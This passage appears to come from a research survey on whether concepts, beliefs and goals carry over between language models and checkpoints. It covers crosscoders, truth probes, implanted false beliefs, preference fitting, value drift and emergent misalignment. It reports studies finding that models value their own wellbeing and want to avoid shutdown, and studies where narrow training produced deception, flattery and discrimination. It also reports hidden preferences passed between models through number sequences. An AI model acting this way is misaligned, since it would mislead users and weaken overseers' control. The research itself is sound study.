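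Any figure for how many features two models share needs a baseline, which is how many features match between two auto-encoders trained on the same model. Suppose that 38 per cent of Model A's features have a match in Model B. If a second auto-encoder for Model A matches only 42 per cent of the first one's features, most of the mismatch between the models may come from the auto-encoders. If it matches 90 per cent, the 38 per cent would be good evidence that the models differ. Researchers should calculate both figures with the same matching rule, so a study that correlates activations can't use the baseline from Paulo and Belrose, who compared directions.

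### One dictionary for two models

Instead of training two auto-encoders and matching their features afterwards, researchers can train one on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, call this a crosscoder. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but a separate decoder vector for each model. For a base model and the chat model made from it, the reconstructions are:

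ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

ĥ(chat) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j, the d's are its two decoder vectors and the b's are constants. The two vectors can point in different directions, and Lindsey and colleagues still treat the feature as the same if it is active on the same data.

The lengths of the two vectors indicate which model uses the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this as follows, where B is the length of the base model's vector and C is the length of the chat model's:

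Δ = ½ × [1 + (C − B) / max(B, C)]

They call a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

| B | C | Δ | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | None of the three |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Chat-only |

Minder and colleagues show that the base model may already have a feature that the crosscoder identifies as chat-only, so such a feature is not necessarily a concept the model acquired when its developer trained it to chat. The original crosscoder penalises the lengths of both vectors. Suppose a feature with a strength of 1 should have a vector of length 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Keeping the base vector at its full length adds 0.5 to the training loss through the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.5² = 0.25 through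 error. Training therefore shrinks the base vector to zero, and Δ rises from 0.75 to 1, although the base model has the feature too.

The crosscoder can also represent the same information with different features in each model. For example, it might use a single feature for polite refusals in the chat model, but combine separate features for politeness and refusal in the base model. The polite-refusal feature would then seem unique to the chat model, even though both models contained the information.

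When Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, it labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. A further test indicated that the information in most of these features was also present in the base model. A second crosscoder, which kept only the strongest features and had no penalty on length, largely avoided this problem. Its chat-only features included one that activated when a user said something false and another that responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?"

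*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias in the other direction. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations from one list of features, so it tends to favour features that help with both. This matters most when the models have separate origins, because they may have more real differences. A shared feature is also partly a result of the design, because the crosscoder calculates a single strength for it from both models' activations. A strength that helps reconstruct both models' activations might still differ from the one that either model alone would have produced. Researchers could check this by trying to predict a feature's strength from each model separately.

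Features that seem to belong to only one model can be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these features tend to be active more often than shared features and to respond to several unrelated things. An atomist would have trouble saying what content such a feature gives one model that the other lacks.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through a series of checkpoints. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. Changes in the vector's length can show the feature appearing or fading, and changes in its angle can show the feature's direction drifting. Lindsey and colleagues had already seen similar drift between the layers of a single model. Most features kept their direction better than chance would predict, but the direction still changed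 substantially.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues study fine-tuning another way in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They start with an auto-encoder trained on the original model, then train it further to see how its features change. This makes it easier to match later features to earlier ones, because the auto-encoder isn't retrained from a new random seed.

None of this fully settles whether a concept has survived training. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different text. For Cappelen and Dever's retrained duck-recognition program, a crosscoder might show one feature fading and another growing. That would be consistent with either one concept having replaced another or a single internal state having changed its reference.

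### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can be active on the same text and still have different effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish evidence that two things occur together from evidence that changing one changes the other. An auto-encoder provides only the first kind of evidence. If a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request, researchers can use it to predict refusals, but an earlier part of the network might be causing both the feature and the refusal.

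The difference between when a feature is active and what it causes matters even more in comparisons between models. Suppose two models each have a feature that is active when a user asks for help with a weapon. Increasing the feature's strength makes the first model refuse, but in the second it only adds a warning or has no effect. The features' activations match, but a prediction about refusals based on the first model would fail for the second. A representationalist would therefore need to compare the features' causal roles as well as their activations.

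Minder and colleagues ran a causal test on Gemma's base and chat versions. They took the base model's activations in one layer, added features from the crosscoder, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the next-token predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding all the features closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over the first few words. With the second crosscoder, the half of the selected features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap over those first words, and the other half closed 6 per cent. So Δ identified features in that crosscoder that mattered to how the chat model began its replies. With the original crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

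However, over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the difference between the two models' behavior slightly more than the part it did reconstruct. Comparing only the listed features could therefore miss much of what makes the models behave differently.

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations, and they can also transfer these vectors between models. They can often use the same vector unchanged in different versions of one model, and Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which directions that affect behaviour stayed stable through fine-tuning. To transfer a vector between unrelated models, researchers first need a way to translate one model's activations into the other's. In 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues reported learning such translations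 and using them to transfer steering vectors that changed how models responded to harmful requests.

A successful transfer is better evidence of a shared causal role than a correlation is, but the translation may be partly responsible for the result. If researchers fit it to examples of refusal, it might turn almost any vector into one that causes refusals. They can guard against this by fitting the translation to unrelated text and checking that other vectors of the same length don't have the same effect.

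Grindrod notes that researchers steering a model often have to strengthen a feature beyond its normal range to get a noticeable result, and that this can reduce the model's output to nonsense. To find out what the feature does in ordinary use, they should also remove it from each model and see whether the same behaviour disappears.

Two models with features that match in both activity and effects may still share only a concept. Matching features for "Paris" and "France" don't show whether both models affirm that Paris is in France, and neither do similar neighbours for the two words. To compare the models' beliefs, researchers need to find out how each model combines the concepts and whether it treats the resulting claim as true.

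## Whether measures of belief carry over between models and checkpoints

Two models share a belief only if they have matching concepts, form the same proposition from them, and take the same attitude towards it. Researchers usually look for beliefs with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe that works in one model may fail in another even when both models believe the same things.

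### From concepts to a log of beliefs

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour. The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what the system believes, wants and supposes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

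No current method comes close to this. Sparse autoencoders mostly give a list of active concepts. Some models reason in words before they answer, but those words are not a reliable log because they can leave out or misdescribe what led to the answer.

Chalmers also describes a method that Feng and colleagues published in 2024. They trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name the model had linked to which country. Using all three, they could tell, for example, that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. The method deals with how concepts combine, but only for kinds of sentence that the researchers chose beforehand. It also doesn't extend easily to goals, because researchers can train a truth probe on sentences they know to be true or false, but they have no similar list of what a model wants.

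Comparing two models' logs would require a common language for the entries. Chalmers suggests using our own sentences where possible, though he allows that a system could have thoughts that no human sentence expresses. Even then, the word "football" might refer to different sports in the two logs. He also suggests replacing words like "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which depend less on the system's surroundings. Such entries should still help predict what each model will do, but they would hide cases where the two models' beliefs are about different liquids. Logs meant for comparison should therefore state whether they record wide content, which depends on the system's surroundings, or narrow content, which does not.

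A missing entry could also mislead. A system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for any *q*, so no log can be complete. If a belief appears in only one log, the other model may lack it, or nobody may have looked for it there. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking both models for the same list of propositions, using the same prompts. They would also need to know that a credence of 0.8 means the same in both logs. They could help establish this by having each model choose between tests with different known chances of success, as in the comparison of the two coding agents.

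### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal state counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the state should usually be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. A researcher can check this in one model with a list of settled facts, but other properties coincide with truth on such a list, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. This also complicates comparisons between models, because the probe for Model A might track truth while the probe for Model B tracks popular opinion. The two probes would give the same readings for capital cities but different readings for facts that most people get wrong, so a comparison should include some of these facts.

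Coherence means that a probe's readings of a model should be consistent with each other. If the probe reads "Paris is in France" as true, it should read "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the reading. Researchers can test this in one model without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

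Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires one method of reading a model to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. It doesn't require the method to work across different models. They regard the condition as partly pragmatic. A model might keep track of truth differently for each subject, but then researchers wouldn't know how to read its beliefs about a new one.

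Use means that the model relies on the state as it would on a belief when it produces text. For example, a model might advise someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. This condition is harder to test than the others because a belief's effect depends on the model's other states. A model that wanted the person to get wet could use the same belief to advise against an umbrella.

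Researchers can therefore test one model at a time against all four conditions. If two models pass, there is good reason to ascribe beliefs to both, but they may or may not share any of them. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while a model's weights change. By their standards, a checkpoint could have beliefs even if the next checkpoint had quite different ones.

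### Three results that people call generalisation

When researchers report that a probe or a method of probing generalises, they may mean any of the following.

| What they did | What success supports |
|---|---|
| Trained a probe on some topics and tested it on others in the same model | The probe reads something more general than a single topic |
| Trained a separate probe in each of many models, using one recipe | Each model distinguishes true from false in a way that the recipe can find |
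| Trained one probe and used it in another model or checkpoint | The two models arrange this distinction in similar ways |

A probe's success on new topics helps show that it measures belief, but only in the model it was tested on. To compare beliefs across models, a representationalist needs a working probe for each model, and the probes can differ. If each probe meets the four conditions in its own model and both classify "Paris is in France" as true, then both models seem to have that belief, even if different directions in their activations represent it.

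Two models can share a belief even if the same trained probe doesn't work in both, because their activations may be ordered differently. If the probe does work in both, the models represent truth in similar ways, but they could still disagree about any particular sentence. To show that they share a belief, researchers have to compare the two models' readings for that sentence. A reusable probe is still useful for gathering evidence, because it lets researchers read a new model without first collecting labelled examples from it. It also matters to holists who think that content depends on relations between representations.

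### New topics in the same model

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes may have been detecting something like whether "Paris" and "capital of France" usually appear together, which they do whether or not the sentence is negated.

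Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for representations of truth that would persist under such changes. As Herrmann and Levinstein report, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without a single feature for truth. They also altered activations along these directions to see whether a model would then misjudge statements.

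In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that probes can do badly when the topic or format changes. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested them on three other sets of questions and claims. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC for each of eight models was between 0.39 and 0.66.

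The models still encoded the difference between correct and incorrect answers. On a further data set, HaluEval, the transferred probes had AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47, but a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction. Training on three data sets and testing on a fourth raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five models, but to 0.56 at most in three versions of GPT-2.

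Other probes have done better on new topics without such training. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested them on a harder set in the same model. The probes were 67.8 per cent accurate in DeepSeek's R1 and 50.7 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Guessing among the four answers would give about 25 per cent. Training the probes further on 19 of the new questions made almost no difference.

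### One recipe in many models

Cho and colleagues trained a new TruthfulQA probe for each of 11 models from five families, and all the probes worked, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.97. They also reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions and classified each new answer by whether it was closer to the average position of the correct answers or of the incorrect ones. This simple rule did about as well as the probes.

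Bürger and colleagues found a small group of dimensions that separated true from false statements in several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues later described this as a universal truth subspace, which is universal in the sense that similar structure appears in each model.

The method for making probes work on new topics is less general. It worked in models trained to follow instructions and largely failed in GPT-2, a base model. But the GPT-2 versions were also the smallest models in the comparison, so Cho and colleagues note that they can't tell whether size or instruction training explains the difference. Testing large base models and small instruction-trained ones would help separate the two.

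It is also unclear how far these probes measure belief. Their training labels marked which answers are correct, not which ones the model accepts. A model may confidently write that Sydney is the capital of Australia while a probe detects that the answer is wrong. In one model, pushing activations along the probe's direction changed the error rate from 61 per cent at one extreme to 52 per cent at the other, while pushing them along a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. So the model used whatever the probe detected, but most of its errors remained. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, that is some evidence of a belief-like state, though the model's answers seem to depend heavily on other things.

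### One trained probe in another model

Probes rarely work in an unrelated model without adjustment. Cho and colleagues found that a probe trained on the smallest GPT-2 had an AUC of 0.59 on the next larger GPT-2, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on that larger model. Probes did no better than chance when moved from the larger model to the smaller one, or between GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.

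Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around the lack of common dimensions by describing each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The angle between activations *u* and *v* is:

s(u, v) = arccos[u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)]

In the earlier example of Models A and B, suppose "cat" and "car" are the anchors. The angle between "dog" and "cat" is about 37 degrees in both models, and the angle between "dog" and "car" is about 53 degrees, even though the coordinates of "dog" differ between the models. With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on one model's angles can then run unchanged on another's.

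With this method, probes that predicted the correct answer to general-knowledge questions with two possible answers had an average AUC of about 0.96, both in the model they came from and in other models. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when transferred between a Llama model and a Mistral model, even though the two have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length.

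The results on TruthfulQA were worse. Transferred probes had an AUC of about 0.73, compared with 0.89 for probes trained on the same model. Most of the difference came from a small Llama model that often answered these questions wrongly. Its own probe worked well on it, but every probe from another model was close to chance. Perhaps the transferred probes were partly detecting which answer a model was about to choose, which is nearly the same as detecting the correct answer when the model is usually right. If so, the probes show that models represent their upcoming choices in similar ways, and the choices themselves would be just as good evidence of what the models believe.

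When a probe fails to transfer, that doesn't show that the second model lacks the distinction. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict, partway through a mathematical solution, whether it would turn out correct. Probes from other models had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS, but one trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.79.

Researchers can instead learn a mapping from one model's activations to another's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does this with two small Pythia models. Probes from the smaller model worked reasonably well in the larger one on most data sets, but not on those involving computer code or language identification. Retraining the probes on the same features restored their performance, so the features had kept the relevant information, but the probes had to combine it differently.

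### Using an old probe on a later checkpoint

Checkpoints in one lineage keep their activations in the same order, so a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint is more likely to work on a later one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise harmful requests. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from another model's outputs. Between each base model and its successors, the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC fell by no more than 0.015 on either of two test sets, and sometimes rose.

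If a representation's direction turns by 30 degrees, about 87 per cent of the separation between the two groups remains along the old direction, because cos 30° is about 0.87. If the groups started far apart, a probe that uses the old direction can still separate them. So a change in direction doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the distinction.

These probes measure harmfulness, not truth, and they also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of requests that only sounded harmful. They might have carried over partly because each model and its successors represent alarming words in similar ways. A truth probe could carry over after further training for an equally superficial reason, such as tracking popular opinion.

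How well a probe works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports on probes that predict how well a model will do on a task. One design, trained after 200,000 steps of pretraining the open model OLMo 3, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint. Another design's AUC dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

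Even if probes can read whether a statement is true in two checkpoints, only one of the checkpoints may use that information in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to be useful assistants. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect it, and post-training corrected this. By the middle layers, the correction was in the activations for the words after the statement, such as the question about it, and not in those for the statement itself.

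Post-training can also make a model worse at using what it represents. Probes could distinguish certain German texts written by people from those written by AI systems, but the models' own answers were poor and, on average, got worse after post-training. A researcher who relied on probes alone would miss both changes. For a representationalist, a base model that represents the truth of a negated statement but doesn't use it when answering may not yet have the belief that its successor has.

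### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can test more directly whether a belief carries over by giving a model a belief and then changing its weights. An early way to give a model a belief was to edit the layer that seemed to store a fact. Chalmers describes how researchers made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the new belief didn't support an inference we would expect it to.

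Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, use a method closer to ordinary learning, in which they train a model on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. They compared two ways of doing this with five false claims and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. In one, they trained the post-trained model directly. In the other, which they call grafting, they trained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the post-trained model:

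grafted weights = post-trained weights + change learned by the base model

On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the claims rose from about 10 to 93 with direct training and to 82 with grafting. So a change that the base model learned gave its successor much the same belief, even though the successor had never trained on the documents. This is good evidence that a belief can survive a large difference in weights within one lineage, but it doesn't show that the same change would work in an unrelated model.

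Training on invented documents can also affect beliefs about things the documents never mention. After direct training on documents about AI systems' behaviour, the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 per cent to 55 per cent. After grafting, it rose to 25 per cent. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift. The difference doesn't rule out that the two trained versions share the implanted belief, unless the content of a belief depends on all of a model's other beliefs, as radical holists hold.

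Probes from the original model gave less clear evidence of reality drift. Their AUC for distinguishing real from fictional things was 0.84 in that model, 0.65 after direct training and 0.75 after grafting. The models' answers suggested that invented things had come to seem real, but the main change in the probe readings was for real things, whose average probability of being real fell from 76 to 60 per cent after direct training. The trained models' beliefs might have changed, or the old probes might no longer have measured them accurately. To find out which, researchers could train a new probe on the altered model, using unrelated facts that it still answers correctly. If the new probe distinguished real from fictional things as well as the old one originally did, the lower AUC would be due to the old probe.

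The timing of the training also matters. Nutter and colleagues trained another model on invented documents before teaching it to follow instructions. It came to believe in the things the documents described, but its belief in other made-up things was only about 5 percentage points higher than in a similar model that hadn't seen the documents. So a chat model directly trained to believe something may be a poor guide to models that learned the same thing earlier in training.

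Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models hold implanted beliefs, using truth probes, questioning over several turns and tests of how broadly a model reasons from the belief. A model might answer "1931" when asked what year an invented bridge opened, but it might be unable to work out the bridge's age, or it might abandon the date as soon as a user doubts it. If two checkpoints both give the right date, a researcher should put both through these harder tests before concluding that they share the belief.

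## Whether goals carry over between models and checkpoints

Probes are harder to train for goals than for beliefs, so most studies that compare goals across models look at what the models choose, say or do. Two models can behave the same way for different reasons, so these studies need careful reading.

### Telling a shared goal from a shared habit

Suppose three AI travel agents all book the train from London to Edinburgh. Agent A wants to keep emissions low, Agent B wants to keep the cost low, and Agent C has learned to book whatever comes first in the list. The train is the cleanest, cheapest and first-listed option, so a researcher can't tell the agents apart from this booking alone, but can by changing the options.

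| Options | A (low emissions) | B (low cost) | C (first in the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train is cleaner, cheaper and listed first | Train | Train | Train |
| Train is cleaner and cheaper, but the plane is listed first | Train | Train | Plane |
| Train is cleaner and listed first, but the plane is cheaper | Train | Plane | Train |
| No trains; the coach is cleaner, but the plane is cheaper and listed first | Coach | Plane | Plane |

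In the last row, A loses its usual means and finds another way to the same outcome. If a fourth agent made the same choices as A in every row, that would be some evidence of a shared goal. The evidence would be stronger if both also sent parcels by rail and suggested video calls in place of short trips, because those actions have little in common except lower emissions. Both agents would need the same information, and the researcher should leave emissions out of the instructions, because otherwise the agents may have the goal only because a user gave it to them.

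Agreement across tests like these bears on the question of content, because one outcome explains what both models do. Many studies find only that many models give the same answers to the same questions, which is weaker. That can still bear on the question of evidence if it helps predict how the next model will answer.

### Preferences in 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

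They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, which gives every outcome a score. Each score has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Here Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

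Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function, which assigns each option a score, fitted larger models' choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60 per cent of the time.

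More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that one capable model's preferences can help predict another's, but noise could explain part of the trend. Suppose two models have the same underlying preferences and their utility scores average zero. If random noise accounts for half of the variation in each model's scores, the expected similarity between them is only about 0.5. If noise accounts for a tenth of the variation, it is about 0.9. More capable models answer more consistently, so their scores could be more similar even if their underlying preferences were no closer. Researchers could check this by fitting each model twice, on separate sets of choices, and comparing the two sets of scores.

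Similar scores also don't show that two models want the same thing. "You receive a pet parrot" describes a different recipient for each model that reads it. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If Claude also put its own wellbeing first, the two models would follow the same pattern but disagree about which of them should benefit when only one could. The claim that models want to avoid shutdown is ambiguous in the same way. Each model might want only to keep itself running. The claim would then describe a pattern, much like Block's law about any goal, rather than a single outcome that all the models want.

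### Whether the preferences depend on the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), researchers changed the format of survey questions without changing their meaning, for example by reversing the order of the answers. They also asked models which of two cover letters they preferred. The models' expressed preferences shifted greatly with the format. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes one such effect but not others. Before concluding that two models share a preference, a researcher should therefore check that they agree in more than one format.

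*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a different explanation for inconsistent choices, which is that one model may contain several orderings. A small example shows how this could produce cycles. Suppose a model has three rankings of x, y and z, and uses one at random each time it answers:

- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

Each of the model's rankings is coherent, but the model will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. No single ranking fits these choices. Two models might share only one of their rankings, in which case "these models prefer x" would be true only in situations that elicit that ranking.

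Mazeika and colleagues found a low rate of cycles, which makes this unlikely for large models answering their questions. But those questions all had the same form. A model that used one ranking for them and another when giving advice or writing code would still have passed the test.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

A preference that affects only a model's answers about its preferences is a poor candidate for a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences affect other behaviour in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the choice experiment with religions, animals, countries and policies. A utility function fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the rest.

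Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the model had ranked that outcome highly, such as saving lives in a country it favoured. In the other, it had ranked the outcome low. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which version of the prompt each came from.

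| What the researchers compared | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for the outcomes they preferred. The second row shows that they could improve their work and that the panel could detect the improvement, so neither a lack of ability nor an insensitive panel explains this result. The last row shows that what the prize would fund did sometimes affect the models' work. The work got worse when the prize would fund harmful causes, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Developers had probably trained models to avoid such causes.

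The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may have doubted that a better essay would change who won, so even a model with a real preference could have had no reason to try harder. But the experiment changes the route to the outcome, as a test for goals should, and the preferences failed it in all seven models. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Fitted preferences therefore support predictions about what similar models will choose and perhaps recommend, but give little reason to expect the models to work towards those outcomes.

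### Opinions at successive checkpoints

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models through post-training, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. At each checkpoint they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They call the resulting pattern the model's values, but they measured the stance of its answers, so the study is mainly evidence about behaviour.

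Researchers fine-tuned every model separately on two data sets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and about 72 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers, and 67 per cent of its relevant examples were supportive. After training on WildChat, the probability that the smaller Llama model gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, coming close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15 points.

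Fine-tuning on the same data moved the two families' opinions in the same direction, while fine-tuning copies of one base model on different data moved their opinions apart. The fine-tuning data would therefore be a better guide to these opinions than the base model. It is less clear whether the models acquired a goal. The Alpaca models became more supportive on other topics too, so they might only have picked up an agreeable tone. A model that wanted more immigration should also favour it in tasks where nobody asks for an opinion, such as choosing which facts to include in a summary.

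Developers often follow fine-tuning with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. Bhatia and colleagues report that this stage mostly left the models' stances unchanged. Their figures include some larger shifts, with support on climate change rising by 20 points under one algorithm and by 27 under another.

The researchers suspected that the ranked answers in popular data sets usually take the same side and differ mainly in style. To test this, they built a set of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive answer and one opposed answer. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the DPO algorithm raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. The PPO algorithm, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, hardly changed the model's support, whichever side they marked as better. So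 an opinion's survival through one round of training is good evidence about the next round only if that round uses similar data and a similar algorithm.

### Narrow training with broad effects

GPT-4o's change of character after training on insecure code is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. This result alone does not show that models in general acquire harmful goals in this way. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models from four families. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

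Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were clearly worse after training on insecure code in both of two runs with different random seeds. Three more were clearly worse in only one run. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the difference between the versions was 0.99 points in one run, which could have been chance, and 2.06 in the other. A single run is therefore weak evidence about what the same model will do when someone repeats the training, and even weaker evidence about other models.

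Checkpoints from the same run can also behave very differently outside the task they were trained on, even when they are almost equally good at that task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no detectable misalignment, but its alignment deteriorated sharply soon afterwards.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight other open models on 13 data sets, including bad advice and insecure code. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training. If r is the rate of one kind before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is:

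Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for instance, is half of the largest possible rise, so Δ is 0.5. The average score across behaviours and data sets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Versions trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed, so the bad answers seem to have caused the increases.

Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. In Qwen3.8, the addition reached the attention components of only 16 of the 64 layers, which may be why the training had less effect on that model.

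Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), and that only models with more than 200 billion parameters were consistently affected. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters. Their results show that small models can change a lot when the training data differ.

Models that misbehave equally often may misbehave in different ways. Many studies score a model by how often it gives a misaligned answer to eight standard questions. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, Domingues and colleagues found that 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of misbehaviour. One model might deceive more while another discriminates more, so calling both misaligned doesn't identify a goal they share. Neither study tested whether a model would still pursue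 a harmful outcome when the route to it changed. Their results are evidence about how models behave, and about how far one model's behaviour is evidence about another's.

Researchers might make better predictions by measuring the new model itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If one such predictor worked on models it wasn't fitted to, developers could estimate the risk before training without assuming that their model resembled GPT-4o.

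### Preferences passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that referred to owls, they trained a student model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same model.

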